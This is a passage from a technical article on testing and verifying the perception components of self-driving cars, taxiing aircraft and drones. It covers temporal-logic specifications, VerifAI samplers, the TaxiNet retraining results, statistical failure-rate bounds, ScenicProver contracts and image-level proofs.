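The simulations that remain are hard for a perception system because it has little time to react. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on paths that cross at right angles, and are equally far from the crossing point. When they are 75 metres apart, each is 53 metres from that point. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 33 metres, so the self-driving car has to start braking within about a second. The first images may also show only the front of the other car beside a wall. Without the requirement,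 the dataset would contain many easier sequences in which the other car is clearly visible from far away.

Once the car is within 75 metres, the requirement no longer restricts anything. The car may stay hidden until it is 20 metres away, or for the whole simulation. An author who needs the car to become visible can add `require eventually ego can see car`.

A rejected simulation wastes more computing time than a rejected still scene. Scenic can stop a simulation as soon as an "always" condition fails, but it has to run the simulation to the end before it can determine that an "eventually" condition has failed. If one in ten 30-second simulations satisfies an "eventually" requirement, getting one accepted simulation takes an average of 300 seconds of simulated time.

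Authors also have to check which part of a formula a temporal operator covers. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, a condition outside any temporal operator applies only to the first time step. In `require (distance to car > 20) and always (ego can see car)`, the car must stay visible throughout but may come closer than 20 metres after the start. Monitors are still useful for rules that involve counting, such as "hidden for at least 20 steps in a row". In Scenic 3, a program has to activate each monitor with a `require monitor` statement.

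### Specifying the system instead of the detector

The requirement that a detector find every car is hard to state formally. Nobody has a formula that determines from an image's pixel values whether it contains a car. In a simulation, the labels provide the answer, but the specification must still define how closely a box has to fit and which cars count. Doubtful cases include a car 300 metres away, a car with only its wing mirror showing, and a reflection in a shop window. Whatever the limits, the specification would treat a missed car in a distant car park the same as a missed car directly ahead.

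Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, consider a formal specification for a perception component extremely difficult to write, if not impossible. Their toolkit, VerifAI, therefore usually tests perception as part of a complete system. For TaxiNet, Boeing's aircraft taxiing system, the main specification is:

□(CTE ≤ 1.5)

The square means "always", and CTE is the cross-track error, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres. The simulator tracks the aircraft's position, so software can check the formula without interpreting any images. If the neural network's error is too small or brief to push the aircraft out of this band, the system still passes.

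Such a formula can reveal perception errors that its author did not anticipate. Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network based on SqueezeDet estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. The specification required a minimum distance from the cones and a lane change without overshoot. VerifAI varied the positions and angles of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. In the resulting simulations, the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed into the vehicle.

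The disadvantage of a system-level specification is that a violation does not show which component is at fault. In a CARLA experiment, Fremont and colleagues tested a driving agent that turned right while another car ran a red light. The specification required the cars to stay more than 5 metres apart. The cars violated this requirement in about 21% of 2,000 simulations on one map and 17% of 2,000 on another. The agent had no perception component, so retraining a detector would not have fixed these failures.

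### Robustness values

A result of "violated" or "satisfied" gives a search little to work with, because an aircraft 1.6 metres from the centreline gets the same result as one in the grass. A robustness value, written ρ, measures how far a simulation was from violating its specification. It is positive if the simulation satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. The appendix to *ScenicRules* gives the definition, which builds the value up from the parts of the formula:

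- For a comparison such as CTE ≤ 1.5, the value is the margin, 1.5 − CTE.
- For "not A", it is the value of A with the opposite sign.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two values.
- For "always A", it is the smallest value of A over the period.
- For "eventually A", it is the largest value of A over the period.

In most of the TaxiNet tests, the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so "always within 1.5 metres" would often have failed immediately. Fremont and colleagues used a weaker specification, which requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end. The invented run below lasts 30 seconds and, for simplicity, has one measurement every 5 seconds.

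| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centreline (m) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Margin (m) | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smallest margin from this time on (m) | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last row is the value of "always within 1.5 metres" from each time onward. "Eventually, within 10 seconds" takes the largest of its first three entries, so ρ is 0.3 and the run passes. If the aircraft had drifted to 2 metres at 25 seconds, the margin there would have been −0.5. That would have lowered the entry for 10 seconds to −0.5, and the run would have failed with ρ = −0.5.

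The value can be misleading when a formula combines different units. If A holds with 3 metres to spare and B with 0.5 seconds, "A and B" gives 0.5, although 0.5 seconds may be the more comfortable margin. Engineers can avoid this by first dividing each margin by a typical value.

Averages of ρ can show a system performing worse as conditions get harder. Vin and colleagues required their simulated robot vacuum to clean more than a third of a room within five minutes. They ran 25 simulations at each of six toy counts, from 0 to 16. Average ρ clearly declined as they added toys, and up to 44% of the simulations with 16 toys violated the specification.

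### How VerifAI searches for failures

VerifAI repeats the following steps:

1. A sampler chooses values for everything that may vary, such as the time of day and the starting position.
2. The simulator runs the system under test with these values and returns a recording.
3. A monitor calculates ρ, or another score that the user has defined.
4. If the score is below a threshold, VerifAI saves the chosen values in an error table.
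5. If the sampler is active, meaning that it learns from earlier results, it uses the score to choose the next values.

The example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* uses a threshold of 0.5, which suits a monitor that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If ρ is in metres, the same threshold would count a run as a failure even if the aircraft stayed 0.3 metres inside its limit. The example also saves only the violations. If 30 of 100 failures happened in rain, the engineer can't tell whether rain matters without knowing what share of the successful runs were rainy.

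A Scenic program normally defines a fixed distribution, which an active sampler could not change. External parameters solve this. They are values that a search algorithm chooses, while Scenic draws everything else as usual:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
ego = new Plane at (0, VerifaiRange(0, 2000)),
    facing Range(-30, 30) deg
```

Here VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler chooses how far along the runway the aircraft starts, and Scenic draws the angle at random.

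VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists two passive samplers, random and Halton, and three active ones: cross-entropy, Bayesian optimization and simulated annealing. They suit different tasks.

**Random sampling** draws each value independently. It is the simplest choice, and the share of failed runs directly estimates the failure rate under the program's distribution. However, it can leave gaps by chance. If a range is divided into eight equal parts, eight random draws leave nearly three of them empty on average.

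**Halton sampling** fills such gaps with a fixed sequence of evenly spread points. For one parameter, the basic sequence starts at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8 of the range. The first eight points include one in each eighth of the range. Scenic uses this sampler for external parameters unless the program selects another.

**Cross-entropy sampling** adjusts the probabilities so that values that led to failures are drawn more often. This helps when an engineer wants many examples of a failure, for instance to retrain a network.

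**Bayesian optimization** builds a statistical model that predicts ρ for untested values and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests a point where the predicted ρ is low or the uncertainty is high. The extra calculation is worthwhile when simulations are slow and the engineer wants to find a severe failure in few runs.

Simulated annealing randomly changes the current values and sometimes accepts a worse result, which helps it leave a region that looks promising but contains no failures.

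### A cross-entropy update by hand

The cross-entropy sampler divides a continuous range into buckets. According to the Scenic source code, the default is five buckets with equal probabilities. On a 2,000-metre runway, each bucket covers 400 metres.

Suppose four runs in the first batch fail. One started in the first 400 metres and three started between 1,200 and 1,600 metres. The sampler moves the old probabilities part of the way towards these shares. ESIEE's *Stochastic optimization* gives the general rule for a normal distribution, as a weighted average of the old parameters and those of the selected samples. Applied to buckets, it becomes

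new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × share of failures,

where α sets the size of the step. With α = 0.2, the update looks like this:

| Starting position | Old probability | Share of failures | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 400 m | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| 400 to 800 m | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| 800 to 1,200 m | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| 1,200 to 1,600 m | 20% | 75% | 31% |
| 1,600 to 2,000 m | 20% | 0% | 16% |

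The fourth bucket's probability is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 75% = 31%. The three buckets without failures so far each keep a 16% probability, so the sampler can still find failures there.

Repeated updates tend to concentrate sampling on the worst weakness. If the true failure rates are 20% in the first bucket and 60% in the fourth, these buckets are expected to account for 18% and 82% of the failures in the next batch, because the sampler now samples the fourth bucket more often. After many rounds, it may almost never sample the first. An engineer who wants to find several weaknesses can stop early, or exclude the known weakness and search again.

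An author who already suspects where failures occur can give the sampler unequal starting probabilities. For example, `VerifaiParameter.withPrior(Normal(10, 3))` makes the sampler begin with values around 10.

If the chosen values lead to a scene that violates a requirement, Scenic discards the scene before any simulation, so there is no ρ to report. Scenic instead sends the sampler a substitute value, 1 by default. Because the default is positive, the cross-entropy sampler does not count the scene as a failure and leaves its probabilities unchanged.

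The source code warns that users of other active samplers should set this value themselves. Bayesian optimization could otherwise treat the 1 as a real measurement. If valid scenes usually have values between 5 and 50, a 1 looks close to a violation, and the search may concentrate on scenes that Scenic can't generate. If valid scenes range from −30 to 1.5, as they might for TaxiNet, a 1 looks very safe, and the search could avoid a dangerous area next to the rejected scenes.

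### What the TaxiNet tests found

Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers a version of TaxiNet without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they did not know where to expect weaknesses. They later learned the training details, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from that copy.

The Scenic program for TaxiNet's operating domain generated the scenes for more than 4,000 random simulations of 30 seconds each. The aircraft met the weaker specification in only 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%. Plots of ρ against each parameter pointed to three main causes of these failures.

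The system consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim, but did well in the late morning. It also failed at the runway crossing, where the painted lines break off. Aircraft that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres typically veered off the runway, with ρ around −30. This stretch contains only 7.5% of the starting positions, but it could account for most of the runs that left the runway.

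The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 a.m., TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky. At 2 p.m., it did worse under a clear sky, even though those images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon, moves across it during the afternoon, and is much fainter under clouds.

They tested this explanation with a program that kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day, using Halton sampling to spread the times evenly. They ran it once as usual and once with shadows switched off in the flight simulator. Without shadows, the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is better evidence than the original plots because the two sets of images differed only in shadows.

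Scenic's cross-entropy setup keeps separate buckets for each parameter, so it could fail to isolate failures that depend on a combination of parameters. If a system failed only under dark clouds in the morning and clear skies in the afternoon, the sampler would raise the probability of both times and both kinds of sky. It would then also try the harmless combinations more often, which are clear mornings and dark, cloudy afternoons.

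To find the faulty component, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs, replacing the network's estimates with the aircraft's true distance and angle from the centreline. The controller then met the specification every time, so the network's errors had caused all of those failures. This substitution is easy in a simulator and shows which component is at fault, which a system-level formula does not identify.

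### Retraining TaxiNet

The researchers then trained new networks on images from Scenic, using the same number of images and the same training settings as for the original network.

| Training images | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the general program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton samples from the general program | 83% | 0.6% |
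| Extra scenes from the start of the runway and around the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

General retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. Halton sampling barely changed the share of runs that met the specification, but it cut the share that left the runway from 3.9% to 0.6%. If each test had about 4,000 runs, that is a drop from about 156 runs to 24, which is too large to be chance variation in the test runs. The drop could still partly reflect luck in training, because the results cover only one network for each method.

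Neither general network handled the crossing well. For the last row, the researchers used the version of the program with changed weights for the starting position. At the crossing, the resulting network rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. It did worse than the two general networks on the rest of the runway, probably because it was trained on fewer images of that part.

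The comparison with the original network is somewhat unequal because the general program generated both the test scenes and the training scenes for the first two new networks, whereas the original training images came from elsewhere. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because their training scenes matched the test scenes more closely. Even the best network failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

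The researchers also used the cross-entropy sampler to search for failures that remained after general retraining. After about 1,200 runs, it assigned roughly 79% of the probability to starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5% to the first 200 metres. The sampler had independently identified the stretches where the researchers' plots showed the network did worst.

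Finding failures was easier than fixing them. In another experiment, the researchers kept the images from the general retraining, added 20% more and continued training. With additional random scenes, the network met the specification in 85% of runs. With scenes from the learned failure distribution it stayed at 82%, and with scenes from the crossing alone it fell to 73%. In the SqueezeDet experiments, by contrast, a small share of overlapping cars improved detection with little or no loss of performance elsewhere. An engineer therefore has to test a retrained network on the whole operating domain, not just on the failures the retraining was meant to correct.

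### Specifications with ranked objectives

A vehicle has many objectives and sometimes can't meet all of them. If a scooter rider falls in front of it, swerving out of the lane is better than hitting the rider. A single formula that joins all the rules with "and" would count both outcomes as violations.

*ScenicRules* handles such conflicts with a rulebook, a set of objectives in which some have priority over others. Each objective has a weight of 2<sup>m</sup>, where m is the number of objectives ranked below it. The error value of a simulation is the sum of the weights of the objectives it violates. Suppose avoiding a collision (weight 8) ranks above staying in the drivable area (weight 4), which ranks above left and right clearance (weight 1 each), and the two clearances are not ranked against each other. A collision alone then gives an error value of 8, which is higher than the 6 from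 violating the other three objectives together.

The benchmark has 19 objectives in seven groups: safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, precautionary measures, predictability to other road users, progress, and passenger comfort. A user can reorder whole groups. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above some rules of the road.

Each objective also has a violation score for how badly the vehicle broke it. Unlike ρ, this score is positive for a violation. The team adjusted some scores where ordinary robustness was too crude. For example, the area of the car outside the road stops increasing once the whole car is off it, so the benchmark adds the square of the car's distance from the road. The collision score depends on the kinetic energy involved.

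The researchers tested the priorities against human judgement using a dataset in which people had compared possible manoeuvres in 92 driving situations. The rulebook agreed with the human preference in 80.9% of comparisons. A random forest (a machine-learning model) trained on such preferences reached 82.3%. A typical annotator matched the annotators' combined preference only about 84% of the time. Adapting the priorities to each situation raised the rulebook's agreement to about 86%, but the researchers tuned and scored these priorities on the same comparisons.

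Small changes in the definitions affected the results. By default, the car's whole outline has to be on the correct side of the road. Checking only its centre changed the preferred manoeuvre in 69 comparisons and lowered agreement from 81.0% to 79.0%.

The test scenarios consist of 200 Scenic programs for common situations and 27 based on collision reports from California. An algorithm selected the common ones to differ from each other as much as possible. In the larger of two sets, it chose 100 from 3,232 possible combinations of manoeuvres and positions. Every combination it left out differs from a chosen one in at most two of seven attributes.

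The researchers then used the MetaDrive simulator to test two driving agents, a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. An active sampler chose 30 samples from each program, balancing new values against ones that had already produced violations. The average error values in the table range from 0 (no violations) to 1 (every rule violated).

| Scenarios | Runs with a violation: planner | Runs with a violation: learned policy | Average error: planner | Average error: learned policy |
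|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The high violation rates are a poor measure of danger, because breaking a single minor rule is enough to count. The error values are more informative. In near-accidents between vehicles, both agents broke at least one rule in almost every run, but the planner's average error was nearly twice that of the learned policy. Because the sampler searched for violations, these rates do not estimate how often the agents would break a rule in ordinary traffic.

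Ranked objectives also distinguish failures that a single specification would miss. In one program, the test car drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. The test car failed to yield and crashed in one run. In another, it avoided the crash by swerving out of its lane, onto the wrong side of the road and off the drivable area. A test for collisions alone would have passed the second run. These experiments did not test a perception component separately, so an engineer using the benchmark for a camera-based system would still need a substitution like the one for TaxiNet to tell whether the detector or the planner caused a failure.

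## What test results over sampled scenes can guarantee

A guided search can show that a system fails, as it did with TaxiNet. Estimating how often a system fails requires a test in which a fixed program draws every scene at random.

### Why random tests give a bound

The system passes or fails each random test, and its probability of failure, q, is the same every time because the program doesn't change. Scenic's rejection sampling draws the scenes independently, so the number of failures in n tests follows a binomial distribution, however complicated the scenes or the neural network may be. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) treats the whole simulator as an elaborate random number generator, and its bounds depend only on the test results and the chosen confidence.

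The simplest case is a series of n tests without a failure. A system with a success rate of p passes all of them with probability p<sup>n</sup>. If p is very low, such a series would be an unlikely piece of luck. At confidence c, the bound rules out every p for which this probability is below 1 − c, which leaves

p ≥ (1 − c)<sup>1/n</sup>.

For 1,000 tests and a confidence of 99.9%, the success rate is at least 0.001<sup>1/1000</sup>, or about 99.3%.

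The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound extends this to k failures. It takes the largest q at which k or fewer failures in n tests would still have a probability of at least 1 − c. At 99.9% confidence, the upper bounds on the failure rate are:

| Tests | No failures | 1% of tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 1.35% |

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many tests. For example, showing that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenes takes about 69,000 tests without a failure. If each test is a 30-second simulation, that is 24 days of simulated time.

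The confidence level describes how reliable the method is, rather than how reliable the system is. If many engineers each ran such a series, on average no more than 1 in 1,000 would get a bound that is too optimistic. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* that many simulation tools use approximations that give wrong results more often than the stated confidence level allows. For example, the width of the textbook Wald interval is proportional to the square root of p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate. After ten successful tests with no failures, p̂ is 1 and the width is zero, so the formula puts the true success rate at exactly 100%.

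The Clopper-Pearson bound requires each test to either pass or fail, so it cannot be applied to recall averaged over images. An engineer can define a pass, such as "the detector found every car within 50 metres", or use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a looser bound but works for any score between 0 and 1. For n images and confidence level c, the Hoeffding lower bound is the average score minus √(ln(1/(1 − c)) / (2n)). With 1,000 images and 99.9% confidence, the bound is 5.9 percentage points below the average.

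### Mistakes that invalidate the bound

Counting related results as separate tests makes the bound too strong. If 100 simulations produce 10,000 video frames, the engineer has only 100 independent tests, because a detector that misses a car in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

Stopping when the result looks good is another mistake. Suppose an engineer wants to show a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. This takes 299 tests without a failure or 473 with one. If the true rate is just under 99%, a fixed series of 299 tests wrongly confirms the claim about 5% of the time. Extending the series to 473 tests after a single failure raises that chance to about 7.6%, and further extensions raise it more. Budde and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the number of tests in advance or using a method designed for testing in several stages.

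The same problem arises when an engineer tests several versions of a detector and reports the bound for the best one, since that version may have scored best by chance. Vincent and colleagues show that with 20 versions and 95% confidence for each, confidence in the best version's bound can fall to 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. To keep 95% overall, each bound needs 99.74% confidence. For a version that passes all 1,000 tests, this lowers the guaranteed success rate from 99.70% to 99.41%. The engineer could instead test the best version on new scenes.

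Guided search breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution, because the sampler returns to places where the system failed. Suppose a system fails in 60% of scenes at a runway crossing and never fails elsewhere. If the program puts 1% of its scenes at the crossing, the overall failure rate is 0.6%. Once a guided search draws 80% of its scenes there, 48% of its runs fail. Dividing the weight of each crossing scene by 80 would recover the 0.6%, but the weighted results are no longer simple passes and failures, so the Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply to them. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a bound either, because it may have concentrated on the wrong places.

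### When real scenes differ from the program's

All these bounds apply to the distribution that the program defines. The total variation distance, d, between this distribution and the distribution of real scenes is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of scenes.

The scenes in which a system fails form such a set, so the real failure rate is at most q + d. This bound is a special case of a standard inequality: if a quantity always lies between −M and M, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most 2Md. Subtracting 1/2 from a test result of 0 or 1 gives −1/2 or 1/2, so M is 1/2 and the averages differ by at most d. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a framework for moving driving software from simulation to real vehicles, uses the same inequality.

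Suppose the total variation distance d between the program's scene distribution and the real one is 0.05, and a detector passes all 1,000 tests on scenes sampled independently from the program. With 99.9% confidence, its failure rate is at most 0.69% on the program's scenes, but it could be as high as 5.69% on real scenes. A million more passes would bring the 0.69% close to zero but would not reduce the 5 percentage points that come from d.

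A small omission can produce this distance. If 5% of real taxi runs take place in the light rain that the TaxiNet program leaves out, d is at least 0.05, and the system could fail in all of those runs without failing any test.

The failure rate often changes by much less than d. Cutting the share of rainy scenes from a third to 5% gives a d of about 0.28, but lowers the failure rate by only about 5 percentage points for a system that fails in 20% of rainy scenes and 2% of dry ones. The bound is larger because it must also hold for a system that always fails in rain and never in dry weather.

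Engineers rarely know d. Recordings can show that d is large, since any condition that is 5 percentage points more common in reality puts d at 0.05 or more. Showing that d is small would require comparing every possible combination of conditions, including ones too rare to appear in the recordings.

If a classifier can almost always tell a rendered image from a photograph, the distance between the two image distributions is close to 1 and the bound is useless. An engineer who calculates d from positions and weather alone assumes that the renderer doesn't affect the result. For a moving vehicle, small differences in each image can also add up. The bound on a vehicle's total reward in *Sim2Real-AD* falls by an amount that grows with the square of the time horizon. With a horizon of 100 steps, it guarantees nothing once the distance per image reaches about 1%.

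Vincent and colleagues use a less demanding quantity, α, the maximum amount by which this particular system's real failure rate may exceed its simulated one. Adding α to the upper bound on the simulated failure rate gives an upper bound on the real one with the same confidence. They acknowledge that α may be difficult to choose. Measuring it would require knowing the real failure rate, which is what the engineer is trying to find.

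### How ScenicProver combines evidence

Testing a whole system in simulation doesn't use what engineers already know about its parts. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) presents a tool built on Scenic that uses this knowledge.

In ScenicProver, an engineer divides the system into components with stated inputs and outputs, such as a distance sensor, a controller and the brakes. Each component has an assume-guarantee contract, under which the guarantee must hold whenever the assumption does. For example, a radar's contract might require the measured distance to be accurate to 10 centimetres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. The assumption and guarantee are both temporal-logic formulas, and a simulation in which the assumption is false counts as satisfying the contract.

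Three kinds of evidence can support a contract:

- **Tests** give a Clopper-Pearson bound. ScenicProver fixes the number of tests beforehand to avoid the stopping problem.
- **Proofs** in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, give a probability of 1. They suit components with simple code, such as a rule that brakes when the measured distance is too short.
- **Assumptions** carry a probability and confidence that the engineer supplies, perhaps from a manufacturer's specification or a separate test.

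To get a result for the whole system, ScenicProver combines the contracts. If one contract holds with probability at least p<sub>1</sub> and another with probability at least p<sub>2</sub>, they fail with probabilities of at most 1 − p<sub>1</sub> and 1 − p<sub>2</sub>. The probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum, so both hold with probability at least

p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> − 1.

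This works even if the failures tend to occur together. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their confidences multiply, so two results at 99.9% give a combined confidence of 99.8%. The rule becomes weak for systems with many uncertain parts, since ten contracts at 99% guarantee only 90% together.

The weak merge, a rule that Vin and colleagues introduced, combines two contracts that cover different conditions. If contract 1 covers a share a of the scenes and contract 2 covers the rest, the combined probability is at least

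a × p<sub>1</sub> + (1 − a) × p<sub>2</sub>.

The share a is often unknown, so ScenicProver uses a simpler procedure when the engineer has proved contract 1. It samples scenes from the whole program. If the assumption of contract 1 holds in a scene, ScenicProver counts the scene as a success without simulating it. It simulates the others and calculates one Clopper-Pearson bound from all the results. This saves time only if the relevant conditions, such as the weather, can be determined from the initial scene.

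### The emergency braking example

In the first case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. Radar, a laser sensor and a camera each estimate the distance, and the system uses the median of the three values. The radar's contract holds for wide cars, and the laser sensor's contract holds in clear weather. When both conditions are met, the radar and laser estimates are accurate to 10 centimetres. The median of three values lies between any two of them, so it is equally accurate, whatever the camera's estimate is.

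This proof covers about 35% of the scenes, so Vin and colleagues could use the whole eight-hour testing budget on the other 65%. They assumed a contract for the brakes with a probability of 99%. They compared the result with an analysis that made the same assumption about the brakes but tested the perception system on all scenes.

| After eight hours | Tests on all scenes | Proof and tests |
|---|---|---|
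| Scenes counted as successes by proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Successful simulations | 3,374 | 3,446 |
| Failed simulations | 220 | 197 |
| Observed success rate of perception | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the rule for two contracts: 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. Both system bounds hold with 99.8% confidence.

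The counts suggest that the improvement of about 3 points overstates the benefit of the method. Both analyses used the same Scenic program and accuracy requirement, so their observed success rates should agree apart from chance. They differ by 2.55 points, more than five times the standard error of the difference. Only about half a point of the improvement comes from the narrower statistical margin. The difference in success rates may arise because the simulated sensors sometimes exceed the assumed error even in good conditions. ScenicProver would not detect this, because it doesn't simulate the scenes that the proof covers. Simulating a few hundred of those scenes would test the assumption with little computation.

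### The drone example

The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and it must keep approaching a surface that is still far away. It estimates its position from satellite navigation and from a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assumed that each source is accurate to 30 centimetres under its rated conditions, which are good reception for satellite navigation and a horizontal wind of at most 6 metres per second for the camera and motion sensors. They also assumed that the drone follows its commands closely enough in moderate wind.

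The proof covers 53% of the scenes. In eight hours, ScenicProver simulated 1,738 of the remaining scenes and found no failures. Counting the scenes covered by the proof, it had 3,718 successes, which gives a bound of 0.001<sup>1/3718</sup>, or 99.81%, at 99.9% confidence. Testing the whole drone produced 1,752 successes and a bound of 99.61% at the same confidence. As intended, the proof doubled the number of scenes that eight hours could cover.

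Writing proofs has become easier. The researchers spent significant time writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs, so an error by the agent can't cause a false statement to be accepted as proved.

Both case studies modelled the sensors as the true value plus an error, so neither tested a network that interprets images. The braking system's camera, for instance, returns the true distance with a little random noise. ScenicProver accepts components whose inner workings are unknown, so a real detector could replace the modelled camera, but its errors would depend on the scene in ways that simple noise doesn't reproduce. The guarantees also apply only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap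 between simulation and reality to future work.

### Proofs about a perception network

A proof can cover every scene in a defined set without needing a distribution over them. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that most such proofs about neural networks concern local robustness. They show that small changes to one image don't change the output much, but they don't show what happens on other images.

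A guarantee that covers a whole range of scenes requires a mathematical model of the camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces images, to imitate the camera on a taxiing aircraft. Its inputs were the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that represent all other variation. They joined the generator to the controller and calculated the starting positions from which the aircraft is certain to stay on the runway. The generator produced faulty images when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so the team narrowed the range, and the proof does not cover whatever the excluded values would have represented.

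Akinwande and colleagues made the extra inputs physical quantities, such as lighting, so that a reader can tell which conditions a proof covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, tested the method on a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. It works roughly like this:

1. Divide the starting states into 10,000 cells, each a small range of distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second).
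2. Simulate many starting points in each cell. If one leads to a crash, mark the whole cell as unsafe.
3. For each remaining cell, calculate bounds on every pixel that the generator can produce, over all states in the cell and all permitted conditions.
4. Pass these bounds through the perception network and controller to get the possible braking commands, and from them the possible next states.
5. Repeat for each time step. If no possible state is a crash and the car always stops, the cell is safe.

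For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the researchers proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Another 1,825 remained undecided after 550 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all because the analysis had not reached them. Many of the crashes are little evidence of faulty perception, because no braking command could prevent a crash in nearly a third of the grid. Even with the model's strongest braking, a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop.

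Unlike a test, the proof covers every distance, speed and light level in a safe cell, including combinations that a random sample might never contain, and it allows the light to change at every time step. But it assumes that the scene contains one stationary obstacle and that the generator's images match the camera's. Akinwande and colleagues trained the generator on images from CARLA and checked the match only by measurement. If a generator's images never include the aircraft's shadow, a proof based on that generator can't reveal the afternoon failures that random tests found in TaxiNet.

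The researchers also had to simplify the perception network, replacing the benchmark's original attention-based design with a smaller convolutional one. The smaller network's average distance error was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the original. A scenario program can test the original network unchanged.

Other methods replace the learned generator with geometry. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scene reconstructed as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs and calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a continuous range of camera positions. The method handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs, but the result depends on how accurately the reconstruction represents the place. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) guarantees the accuracy of a camera's estimated position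 if the target's shape is known, the camera stays within a fixed range, and nothing else is in view, which rules out a street full of parked cars. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) also finds that geometric models work well for runways and marked lanes but struggle in less orderly surroundings.

### Perception contracts learned from data

A perception contract avoids modelling images. For each true state, it gives a set of estimates that the perception system may output. If a car is 20 metres away, for example, the contract might allow any estimate between 18 and 21 metres. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

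- Conformance: in every permitted state and environment, the real system's estimate lies in the set.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever estimate from the set it receives.

Researchers can prove correctness mathematically because it concerns only the controller and the vehicle's motion. They check conformance, which depends on the network and the images, by sampling. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) applied such contracts to a lane-tracking vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows, and also checked them on images recorded while the systems ran. Li and colleagues later extended the method to an aircraft that lands itself and a drone that races through gates. Their algorithm narrows the permitted environments until it can prove safety or finds a counterexample. It identified a low sun as a possible danger for the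 landing system.

Because this step relies on sampling, it has the same limits as testing. Li and colleagues draw states and environments from a chosen distribution and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the share of estimates that conform to the contract. If all 1,000 samples conform, the inequality guarantees with 99.9% confidence that at least 94.1% of estimates under that distribution conform, whereas Clopper-Pearson would give 99.3%. Both figures hold only if the contract was fixed before sampling. The published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so an engineer should check it on new ones.

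A high conformance rate per image can still be too low for a whole flight. If 99% of estimates conform and errors are independent, all 100 estimates in a sequence conform only 37% of the time. The safety proof does not cover the other sequences, although many of them may end safely.

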